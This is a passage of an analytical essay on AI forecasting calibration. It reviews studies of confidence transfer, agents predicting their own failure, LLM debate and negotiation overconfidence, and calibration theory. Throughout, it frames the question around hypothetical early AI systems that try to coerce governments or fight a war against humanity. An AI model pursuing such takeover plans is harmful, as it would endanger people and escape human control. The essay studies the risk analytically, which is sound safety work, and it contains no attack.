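| One subject | Another of the three | .62 | .63 |
| All three subjects | Misconceptions, medicine and law | .60 | .67 |
| Choosing the likelier of two answers | Stating confidence in one answer | .62 | .63 |

Training on one subject barely helped with the other two. Training on all three helped with new subjects, though less than with familiar ones. Among the new subjects, the gain was largest for misconceptions (.59 to .68) and smallest for law (.55 to .58). On the second measure, training on one subject again didn't help with the others, but training on all three raised the average by about .06 on new subjects and only about .03 on familiar ones. Medicine and law weren't entirely new, since the academic questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that includes both.

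The last row is more worrying for anyone hoping to teach models a general skill of self-assessment. Learning to judge which of two answers was more likely to be right barely improved the models' confidence estimates for single answers, though both tasks seem to require the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues report that the models needed training on both tasks to generalize well. They also cite early evidence from other work that a model's confidence tracks its correctness better in some subjects than in others, after accounting for its ability.

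These results are hard to reconcile with those of Damani and colleagues, whose model improved on six other collections after training on one. Steyvers and colleagues had models imitate examples of good confidence statements, whereas Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for its own attempts and had it reason about its uncertainty. Either difference might explain the better transfer, but no experiment here compares the two methods on the same questions.

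### Agents that learn to predict failure

Forecasting the result of a long task is closer to what McCluskey's early system would have to do. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to make such forecasts in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. Hathidara based the main reward for these forecasts on the Brier score.

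Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from .52 to .68 for chores, from .58 to .72 for adventure games and from .46 to .85 for shopping. But Hathidara trained a separate copy of the model for each simulation and tested it on new tasks in the same simulation. The transfer to a second environment described in the October 2026 preprint consisted of repeating the training there. The method therefore works in more than one setting, which supports McCluskey's expectation of good calibration where tests are easy. The experiments don't test whether an agent trained on chores would be calibrated about shopping.

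The details give some reason to doubt it. When the agent learned from its own live attempts at chores, its ECE fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Its average stated chance of success fell from about 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. As Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from learning this base rate, which doesn't require the ability to tell one task from another. If the agent moved to a setting where it usually succeeded, giving such low estimates would make it badly underconfident.

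The agent did learn something beyond the base rate. Over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from .69 to between .74 and .79, because it recognized earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not get detectably better at telling which of several attempts at the same chore would succeed. Results on this point were better in adventure games, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the calibration reward was responsible. Live training on shopping was inconclusive because the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time.

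### Does confidence follow ability into new tasks?

While training studies test what a model can learn, *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 existing models from eight developers without further training. This single-author preprint from April 2026 reports eight experiments covering eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. It infers confidence mostly from behaviour, such as how many points a model bets on its answer, whether it declines to answer, and whether it turns to a tool for help.

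One experiment gave 11 models about 150 tasks each that required a skill from one of the domains without naming it. A model that is good at arithmetic and bad at spatial reasoning should be more confident when a task secretly depends on arithmetic. Wang's measure of this, the Transfer Influence Index, is

the average over types of behaviour of |ρ(accuracy in the hidden domain, confidence on the task)|,

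where ρ is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. The index can run from 0 to 1, and the models scored between .019 and .175. Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not meaningfully cross from one domain to another.

The index is a poor measure of transfer. It ignores the sign of each correlation, so a model that was most confident on its weakest tasks would score as well as one that was most confident on its strongest. Chance also pushes the index above zero, because with 150 tasks the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a typical size of about .065. Four of the 11 models scored .068 or less.

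Low scores don't prove that transfer is absent, either. Questions within a domain differ in difficulty, and a model with excellent self-knowledge would respond to those differences as well as to its average ability in the domain. That would keep its index well below 1, so it is hard to say how bad .175 is without knowing what such a model would score. The results are compatible with weak transfer, but they are much less direct evidence for it than the fall in calibration that Damani and colleagues measured.

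### Tasks that combine two skills

A novel interaction may be new mainly because it combines familiar skills. A negotiation over a ceasefire, for example, requires language, logistics and a guess at what the other side wants. Wang tested a simple version of this with 112 tasks, each of which drew on two domains, and asked the models beforehand how likely they were to succeed. The Compositional Calibration Error is the average of

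|predicted − actual| on the combined task − |predicted − actual| in its main domain.

Wang reports errors from .434 to .758, which look very large, but some of that may come from the formula. The result of a single attempt can only be 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model that gave itself a 50% chance would miss by .5 every time. If the second gap compares averages over many questions, it would be close to zero for the same model. A perfectly calibrated model could then have an error of about .5, which is within Wang's range.

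Every model's mean confidence was above 73%, and its accuracy on the combined tasks was below 54%, so every model was overconfident by at least 19 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models estimated their chance of getting each part right but did not combine those estimates. A model with a 70% chance of getting each of two independent parts right has a 49% chance of getting both right. This error would grow with the number of parts, and a military campaign has many. But Wang did not test that explanation, and the models were already overconfident on many single-domain questions.

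### Telling models their own scores

If a model doesn't know where it is weak, the obvious remedy is to tell it. Wang gave all 16 models two-part tasks, with each part from a different domain, and counted how often they went ahead on their own in a weak domain and got the answer wrong.

| What the model received | Failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
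| Its own scores in each domain | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that made the decision | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no significant difference (p = .90), but adding an instruction helped somewhat. The fall in the last row is partly automatic, because any part the program hands to someone else no longer counts as the model's failure. In a test where that outside help was right only about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 47%.

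Another experiment gave models feedback on questions in one domain and then checked their bets. Most models bet about the same on related questions as on unrelated ones. Similarly, some models in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues responded poorly to their results, though others became more selective. A summary of past scores is weaker feedback than thousands of scored forecasts in training, so these results don't rule out that a model could learn where it is weak.

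There are other reasons to be cautious about the preprint. Language models wrote the questions, and Wang had not finished using other models to check the answers to the two-part tasks. The text and tables are also sometimes inconsistent. For example, the highest failure rate without information is 93.7% in the text, but a table lists one model at 100%.

### How new were the new tasks?

Some of the new tasks differed from the old ones much more than others did. Hathidara's agents met new chores in a familiar simulation. Steyvers and colleagues changed the subject, and Damani and colleagues changed both the subject and the kind of reasoning, for example from combining paragraphs to solving equations. Wang combined skills that the models had used separately. In all of these studies, the outcome depended on whether the model gave a right answer or completed a task under fixed rules. In a novel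 interaction, it would also depend on what another agent chose to do.

That is a larger change than any of these studies tested. If calibration error rises from 3 points to 21 between one collection of questions and similar ones, we have little reason to expect a system to be well calibrated about a first attempt to coerce a government. The positive results still weaken the strongest version of McCluskey's argument, in which nothing learned on easy tasks would help. A system trained on scored forecasts might be usefully good at telling which unfamiliar ventures were riskier, even if its percentages were badly off.

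The results on broad training also give developers a reason to score a system's forecasts across many subjects, including dealings with people that happen often enough to provide a record. No one knows whether the benefit would extend to dealings without a record. The trained models in the studies by Damani and colleagues and by Hathidara were small by current standards, and larger ones might generalize better. Hathidara did train a version with 14 billion parameters, but trained and tested it only on chores.

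## What can theory guarantee where there is no feedback?

Suppose an AI system has been trained on a million scored tasks and is about to try to coerce a government for the first time. Imagine two possible worlds in which all of those tasks went the same way, but attempts like this one succeed 90% of the time in one world and 10% of the time in the other. The system's training and evidence are the same in both worlds, so it gives the same forecast in each, and that forecast can't match both success rates.

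If the true success rates are *a* and *b* and the system states *p*, then

|p − a| + |p − b| ≥ |a − b|,

so in at least one world its error is half the gap or more, here 40 points. A system that states 50% is 40 points off in either world. One that states 90% is exactly right in the easy world and 80 points off in the hard one. Picking the forecast at random doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every forecast the system might pick. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, as long as both worlds really do fit all the evidence.

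This argument supports McCluskey's doubt that anything would calibrate an early system about novel interactions, but it gives no reason to expect overconfidence, since a system that states 10% in the easy world is badly underconfident. It also doesn't establish how plausible each world is. If a system faced many kinds of novel task, half with a 90% success rate and half with 10%, it could state 50% every time and be calibrated overall, though its forecasts would have no resolution.

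### What the calibration theorems need

Statisticians have proved that forecasters can be calibrated under surprisingly weak conditions. These theorems don't contradict the two-worlds argument, because they all assume that the forecaster learns the outcomes.

Dawid's theorem is that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. The forecaster predicts tomorrow's rain knowing whether it rained today and on every earlier day. Someone then picks a set of days to check, by any rule that uses only what was known before each day's outcome. The forecaster is certain that, as the set grows without limit, the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast will shrink to zero. This is because a coherent forecaster expects its next error to be zero on average, given everything it knows, so it expects its errors to average out in the long run.

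That certainty is only the forecaster's own. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that someone can be perfectly coherent while being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. For the forecasts to be calibrated in fact, Dawid's main condition is that the forecaster's candidate models include the true one and that the data can eventually identify it. In his example, the forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts by treating all values as equally likely. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, the next forecast is

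(r + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 5%. After 100 days, five of them rainy, the forecast is 5.9%. The forecast starts at 50% and stays there until someone tells the forecaster whether it rained.

A coherent forecaster that never learns the outcomes may expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose it thinks a new kind of negotiation is equally likely to have a success rate of 50% or 90%. It should give each negotiation a 70% chance. Without results, it will keep stating 70% while believing that the real success rate is not 70%. This can happen because the forecaster doesn't regard the negotiations as independent, since the result of one would be evidence about the rest. Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see any two events as independent. So a sensible early system might well expect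 its forecasts of a novel interaction to be miscalibrated, without knowing in which direction.

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of events, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. The proof uses an imaginary opponent who controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple version in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. The same strategy works against any deterministic method, Bayesian or not.

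Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature. They prove that by randomizing, a forecaster can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks. Foster and Hart explain that the forecaster does this by making today's error tend to offset earlier ones. Suppose it has rained on more than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast, and on fewer than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The forecaster then chooses at random between 50% and 60%. Rain improves the record at 60% and worsens it at 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected gains and losses roughly cancel, so the record can't drift far whether or not it rains.

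None of this requires understanding rain. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record without predicting anything. Vovk, whose version of the result is stronger, suggests that a forecaster could make any sequence of real events look random in any specified respect.

But the method needs a record of outcomes and many rounds. A forecaster that never learns whether it rained doesn't know which errors to offset. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the calibration error over *T* forecasts generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes at least a hundred times as many forecasts. The opponent also must not see the random choice before acting, or it can ruin the forecaster's calibration as before. An AI's opponent might infer the forecast from how boldly the AI prepares. Foster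 and Hart show that a weaker kind of calibration, which pools forecasts that are close together, is possible even when the opponent sees the forecast first, but it still depends on feedback.

Even with feedback, these results all concern the long run. Kadane observed that no finite series of outcomes constrains a limit, so a forecaster could be wrong a million times and still be perfectly calibrated in the long run. *The calibration question* (1984) criticizes the long-run standard as irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. Finite records have a similar weakness, because one lost war barely changes an average over thousands of familiar tasks.

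### How far can calibration drift?

Weaker guarantees are possible if the new cases resemble the tested ones. Statisticians can measure the difference between two sets of cases by the total variation distance, *d*, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two sets. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

Let *g* be the forecast minus the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. It always lies between −1 and 1, and its average is the system's overconfidence if positive. Moving from the tested cases to the new ones takes a share *d* of the probability away from some cases and gives it to others. At worst, *g* is −1 in all the cases that lose probability and 1 in all those that gain it. Therefore

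|average of g on new cases − average of g on tested cases| ≤ 2d.

At a distance of 0.1, a system with no average overconfidence on tested cases could be up to 20 points overconfident on new ones. At 0.5 the bound reaches 100 points, the maximum possible, so it is useless for larger distances.

Overconfidence would rise by the full 20 points only by an odd coincidence: the system would have been sure of failure but succeeded in the tenth of cases that disappear, and would be sure of success but fail in the tenth that replace them. If it was calibrated on the cases that disappear, its overconfidence can rise by at most 10 points. The limit is also 10 points if it states the same probability throughout, because then only the success rate can change.

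The bound is hard to use because *d* covers outcomes as well as descriptions, and two crises with identical descriptions can end differently. If we compare everything about the cases, the distance between wars and Python tasks is 1, because the two kinds of case don't overlap. The bound needs only the distribution of *g*, though, and that distance would be small if the system were as well calibrated about wars as about Python, which is possible in principle. But measuring it requires a record of forecasts and outcomes for wars, which the system lacks.

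The same difficulty affects conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put a range around a new prediction. Given 99 past errors, it can take the 90th smallest and predict that the next result will fall within that distance of the model's estimate. This will be true at least 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no difference to their probabilities. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much of the guarantee remains otherwise. If the cases are independent and each of *n* past cases is at distance *d* from the new one, the standard method falls short of its target by at most

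n/(n + 1) × (2d − d²).

With 99 past cases and a distance of 0.1, the shortfall is at most about 19 percentage points, so a 90% range still has at least a 71% chance of containing the result. At a distance of 1, the limit on the shortfall rises to 99 points, so the theory no longer guarantees any minimum chance.

Barber and colleagues tighten the bound by giving more weight to past cases that are likely to resemble the new one. On data about Australian electricity use, the standard method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. But new results keep arriving in that series, and the researchers note that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted distances are small.

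*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no method can guarantee coverage under arbitrary changes, and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing both distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gets tighter bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one of its examples, this distance yields a range with guaranteed 90% coverage, which total variation can't guarantee at any setting. This approach still requires knowing that the difference between old and new cases is limited.

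Correcting a system's forecasts with a curve learned on tested tasks is risky for the same reason. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on using calibration curves this way at all. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose a system gives victory, stalemate and defeat a one-in-three chance each, but events to which it gives that chance have happened one time in four. If we correct each forecast to one in four, the three add up to only 75%.

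### When the other side responds

The bounds treat the new cases as fixed, but other agents can change them. An agent can deliberately create the two-worlds problem by concealing information. A government that hides its reserves, for instance, is trying to make a world in which it will fight look like one in which it will give way. An opponent can also behave predictably in thousands of small dealings and then act unexpectedly in the one that matters. The system's error in that one case would barely change its long-run record.

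The forecast itself can also change the outcome. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as performative prediction, but the worry is much older. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023) how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative public forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. A traffic forecast can do this when drivers avoid the road where it predicted a jam. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on can't change anything, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. But an AI that acts on its forecast of a government's behaviour will usually reveal something about that forecast.

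Suppose governments give way 80% of the time to a challenger that shows no confidence, but prepare harder the more confident the challenger seems. If an AI system gives itself a chance *p* of succeeding and acts with that much confidence, its true chance is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A system that learns the 80% figure from past cases and acts on it will succeed only 32% of the time, so it is 48 points overconfident. A forecast of 50% would be calibrated, because the true chance would then also be 50%. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that such forecasts exist if outcomes depend continuously on the forecast. The result doesn't apply to the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, because the weather changes abruptly at 50%.

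The system still has to find the right forecast. If it always states the last success rate it observed, its success rate goes from 32% to 61%, then 44%, then 54%, and gradually approaches 50%. Each step requires enough attempts to measure the new rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the problem as a repeated cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then changes the distribution. Developers can't directly observe that change before deployment.

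Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a stronger result, which holds even if outcomes jump abruptly in response to the forecast. The proof uses a method that is calibrated against any opponent, like Foster and Vohra's, and turns its successive forecasts into a single randomized predictor. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observed outcomes. So people's reactions to forecasts don't by themselves prevent calibration. But the system must observe outcomes while people's way of reacting stays the same, a condition that fails if an opponent learns from each encounter.

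Calibrated forecasts of this kind can also be useless. Perdomo constructs a case where the forecasts match the observed frequencies in every group but explain none of the variation in outcomes. A different predictor would have been more accurate because it would have changed events differently.

Results for repeated games are more encouraging. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) considers players who forecast each other's moves from earlier rounds and choose their best replies. If the forecasts are calibrated, play settles in the long run into correlated equilibria, which are patterns of coordinated moves that no player can gain by leaving. An AI that haggles with the same suppliers every week is in roughly this position, but an AI fighting its first war has no earlier rounds on which to base its forecasts.

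### How new is a novel interaction?

A defender of AI calibration can reply that the two-worlds argument gives too much weight to far-fetched worlds. Few situations are wholly new. A system that has read the history of diplomacy knows a lot about how governments respond to threats, and it could test its calibration by forecasting past crises whose outcomes it hasn't seen. Psychology and economics describe regularities that should hold in many new settings. The record is consistent with a world where people behave as they always have until an AI makes a demand and then do the opposite, but such a world deserves a low probability.

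If the system gives the easy world a weight *w*, its forecast should be

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

With a weight of 5% on the easy world and 95% on the hard one, this comes to 14%. Forecasts like this will be calibrated on average over many novel tasks, even without feedback on each one, if the weights match how often each kind of world turns up.

In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay arguing against AI doom, one participant makes a similar point about abilities, saying that taking control of humans has much in common with running a multinational corporation. Another replies that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best in every relevant area, which they consider very unlikely. This dispute is about capability, but if the overlap is real, a system that had run companies could already have had its forecasts scored on many of the steps in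 a larger plan. Small errors in those forecasts would still compound. If a plan has five independent steps and the system gives each a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 85%, it will put the plan's overall chance at 59% when it is actually 44%. An opponent can also choose to resist at the step the system understands least.

One answer to McCluskey's post, *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world*, is that training would select against badly calibrated AIs because they would, for example, lose money on the stock market. This is plausible for stock-market forecasts, but it applies to a first war only if calibration carries over from scored bets to unscored ones. When Damani and colleagues tested transfer between tasks much more similar than forecasting stocks and forecasting a war, the models' confidence percentages became considerably less reliable.

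Past cases can replace feedback only under a strong assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift. The mix of circumstances may change, but the same circumstances must lead to each outcome with the same probability as before. Barber and colleagues describe a 2019 method that restores the conformal guarantee under this assumption by reweighting past cases. If hostile governments are three times as common among the new cases, the method counts each past hostile government three times. For wars and ultimatums, the assumption is that a government would respond to an AI as it would to a human challenger in the same position. That may be roughly right in a trade dispute, but it is much less certain when the challenger can copy itself and has no population to protect. Reweighting can't solve this problem because the past cases include no such challengers.

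Someone also has to decide which past cases count as similar. An AI's ultimatum might resemble a threat of invasion or a strike by workers whom the country can't replace, and the two could have very different success rates. The philosopher John Norton, in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, argues that no formal system of inductive reasoning can settle such questions by itself, because any non-trivial use of one needs an outside assumption, such as a choice of prior probabilities. A good record on tested tasks can't show that the system's assumptions about an untested one are right, because we would expect the same record in both the easy and hard worlds.

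Developers could test the assumption indirectly by holding out whole kinds of interaction. They could train a system on everything except strikes, have it forecast strikes, and repeat this with 19 other kinds. If the next new kind is exchangeable with those 20, there is at most a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) that the system's calibration error on it will be larger than on all the others. This would be a guarantee about a task without feedback. But the new kind may not be exchangeable with the 20, because developers would have chosen those for having records, and a system planning a war against humanity would face an opponent with strong reasons to make this case unlike the rest.

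## How well do people and AI systems judge their chances in dealing with others?

*The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which participants predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give to hypothetical dilemmas, staged laboratory situations and everyday choices, and estimated the chance that each prediction was right. Despite a lifetime of dealing with other people, they were consistently overconfident, whether they were predicting a roommate or someone they had only interviewed.

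*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 predictions that people made about themselves and others. That is not much worse than the 9 points typical of earlier studies of people, so people don't seem to be unusually overconfident when predicting themselves and others. The book also reports that the gap between confidence and accuracy is unrelated to intelligence, which fits McCluskey's remark about humans.

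Dunning and colleagues found that participants were most likely to be overconfident when they predicted something that most people wouldn't do. Suppose 80% of students would return a lost wallet. Someone who predicts this of every student will be right 80% of the time. Someone who predicts that a particular roommate would keep the wallet, because he is always short of money, is making a prediction that would be wrong for 80% of students. Participants' confidence didn't allow for how often such predictions fail. An AI system could make the same mistake if it relied more on a detailed story about an opponent than on the record of similar cases.

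Other people can also mislead a forecaster on purpose. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples of people judging whether someone was lying. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was .04, not significantly different from zero. Confident judges were more inclined to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true.

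That result is about discrimination and doesn't establish that the judges were overconfident. They may also have had too little skill for their confidence to track. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* describes a review of 45 experiments in which adults were right about children's truths and lies only 54% of the time. Confidence and accuracy had a small positive correlation. If nearly all judges are close to guessing, their accuracy barely differs, so even good self-knowledge would produce only a weak correlation.

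### When only one side can win

Neale and Bazerman (1992), in *Negotiating Rationally*, list overconfidence about getting a favourable outcome among seven common mistakes negotiators make. Several experiments, including one they published in 1985, link overconfidence to failed settlements, because overconfident negotiators hold out for a better deal than they can get.

Disputes with one winner are useful for measuring overconfidence. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the sides give themselves chances *a* and *b*, their average overconfidence is

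(a + b)/2 − 1/2,

whichever offer the arbitrator chooses, because exactly one of them succeeds. Disputing's *The Psychology of Overconfidence and Mediation*, a guest post on a legal blog, reports that negotiators in such arbitrations overestimated their chances by 15%. If that means percentage points, the average negotiator claimed about 65%. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016), it is not uncommon for both parties to a lawsuit to claim about a 70% chance of winning when mediation begins.

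Bias alone can make the two sides disagree about their chances, even when they have the same information. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments on self-serving judgments of what is fair. In some of them, researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both the same case file, and asked them to predict the judge's award. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate the information selectively, that this bias causes negotiations to fail, and that correcting it makes failure less common.

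But overconfidence doesn't always hurt the negotiator. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports that overconfident bargainers often failed to agree when there was little to share, but made enough concessions to reach agreement when there was a lot. *Overconfidence in Negotiation Revisited* (1997) argues that overconfidence may even help in some negotiations, though earlier research had treated it as an obstacle. A negotiator that gets better deals by being overconfident won't learn from its results to be less confident.

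### Language models in debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten language models in 60 debates, each with only one winner. The debates covered six policy motions adapted from a world schools competition. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it privately placed a "bet" from 0 to 100 representing its chance of winning.

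The researchers then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself. In the first set, they told each model that its opponent was equally capable. In the second, they added that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, they left out the 50% figure but let the two copies see each other's bets.

| Opponents | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates in which both sides ended at 75% or more |
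|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Each debate had one winner, so the average success rate was 50% regardless of who won. The different models were therefore, on average, about 23 points overconfident after their opening speeches and 33 points at the end.

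Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a 75% chance of winning. That is true of the chances themselves, but two forecasters who know different things can both reasonably claim 75% in a particular contest. For example, two card players can each hold an excellent hand and each be right to bet heavily, because such hands usually win. But calibrated players could both claim 75% or more in at most a third of their games. One of the two claims fails in every such game, and at most a quarter of all such claims can fail if the players are calibrated. There must therefore be at least twice as many games in which only one player makes such a claim, even if that player wins them all. The different models far exceeded this limit.

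The models also erred by growing more confident during the debates. Anything that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount, so the two sides' average confidence should stay at 50%. Instead, it rose by about 10 points in the three sets where the models weren't told the odds, and by 7 points where they were.

The timing of the bets may explain some of this. Each model bet just after its own speech, before seeing its opponent's speech from that round. It may have compared its newly strengthened case with the opponent's case as it stood a round earlier, without allowing for a reply of similar quality. The coding agents that grew more confident as they worked may have made a related mistake.

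College debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening bets against different opponents. The debaters seem to have adjusted their estimates much more to the circumstances, though some of that spread may be noise.

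### Thinking about the other side

The models took surprisingly little account of their opponent's strength. In another version, Prasad and Nguyen told each model that its opponent was a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy of the model. The average opening bet was 63.9%, almost the same as against an opponent described as equally capable, but confidence rose less during the debate, by 6.7 points instead of 11.1.

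Telling the models to consider why their opponent might win worked better. Their confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%, but they were still about 20 points overconfident at the end. People may benefit even less when they have something at stake. The Wisconsin Law Journal describes a study in which some lawyers had to think of counterarguments before predicting the results of their own cases. The technique had worked with simulated cases but had no effect on predictions about real ones.

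Debate can still correct a confident model when the question has a right answer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated such questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers didn't become less confident after criticism, though their instructions had told them to be confident. But in 577 cases, the first speaker began more than 90% confident in a wrong answer, and the debate led it to the right one. Policy debates and price negotiations don't have a right answer in this sense.

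### What the debates leave open

The average across both sides doesn't identify which side was overconfident. If two debaters each put their chance of winning at 75%, the first might be right and the second might have only a 25% chance. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a better than 60% chance of beating each of the other models, so a high estimate from such a model could be partly justified.

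Prasad and Nguyen couldn't measure whether models were more confident in the debates they went on to win, because they had no reliable verdicts. Their jury of AI models disagreed about who had won and sometimes reached different verdicts on identical debates. It also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time.

The bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. The models were told to think of them as dollar amounts, and no payoff rule made it optimal to bet the probability they believed. When a model's private reasoning included a number, that number differed from the bet in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. But the models told they had a 50% chance made an average opening bet of exactly 50, so they seem to have mostly understood the scale as intended.

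Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores, or whether it was a reasoning model. That appears to support McCluskey, but ten models are too few to be conclusive, because a correlation in a sample that small has to be stronger than about .63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Debates between different models are also a poor basis for this comparison, because a stronger model should win more often, so its confidence should be higher. Debates between copies of the same model are fairer because each model wins exactly half of them, so the hard-easy effect can't make the more capable models look better calibrated.

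In the copy debates without the 50% reminder, average opening bets ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's much larger chat model averaged 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 56%, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 71%. The larger model in each pair was closer to 50%, which suggests that larger models were better calibrated, but the two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, had similar averages of 70% and 67%. Each average comes from only 12 bets, so a link between capability and calibration remains possible but uncertain. The range of more than 30 points supports McCluskey's expectation that systems will differ widely in how they rate themselves.

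All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether newer models are less overconfident.

### Bargaining skill and knowledge of the other side

Bargaining experiments with newer models mostly measure skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models secured more of the possible gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. A model could do both and still misjudge its chances.

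*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a model's judgment. The researchers had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated partner for up to ten rounds. The partner had a hidden limit on the price it would accept, a hidden degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. In every round, the model made its move and stated its beliefs about all three. Because a program controlled the partner, the researchers knew the truth and could score the beliefs. Their measure averages the errors about the price limit and the urgency with a Brier score for the stance.

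The table shows five of the models. The available gain is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, so an even split would give each side 50%.

| Model | Share of the available gain | Error in beliefs about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | .222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | .271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | .228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | .212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | .251 |

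Grok had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but only middling results. GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model, had by far the worst results, but its beliefs were more accurate than Gemini's. Across all the models, the correlation between the two columns is about −.32. More accurate beliefs went with somewhat better deals, though with so few models this could easily be chance.

As in the debates, experience during the encounter didn't help. For every leading model, the error in its beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, mostly because of mistakes about the partner's stance. Some of the growth may be a selection effect, since negotiations with easily read partners may have ended sooner, leaving harder ones in the later averages. Still, a model that was learning about its partner should have improved somewhat.

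Better information didn't reliably lead to better deals either. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for its partner's hidden traits, calculated from the conversation so far, but this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy. All 13 models earned less when the partner's messages contained real clues to its stance than when they didn't. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

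*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between knowledge and action. Models given information about the other side's preferences accounted for it accurately early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. The opening offers largely determined the agreements. A system that assumed it would succeed because it understood its opponent could therefore be overconfident, even if it understood the opponent correctly.

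These experiments scored the models' beliefs about the other side, not their expectations of what they would achieve. To forecast the result, a model must also predict its own behaviour, including whether it will give too much away to a friendly partner.

### Persuading people

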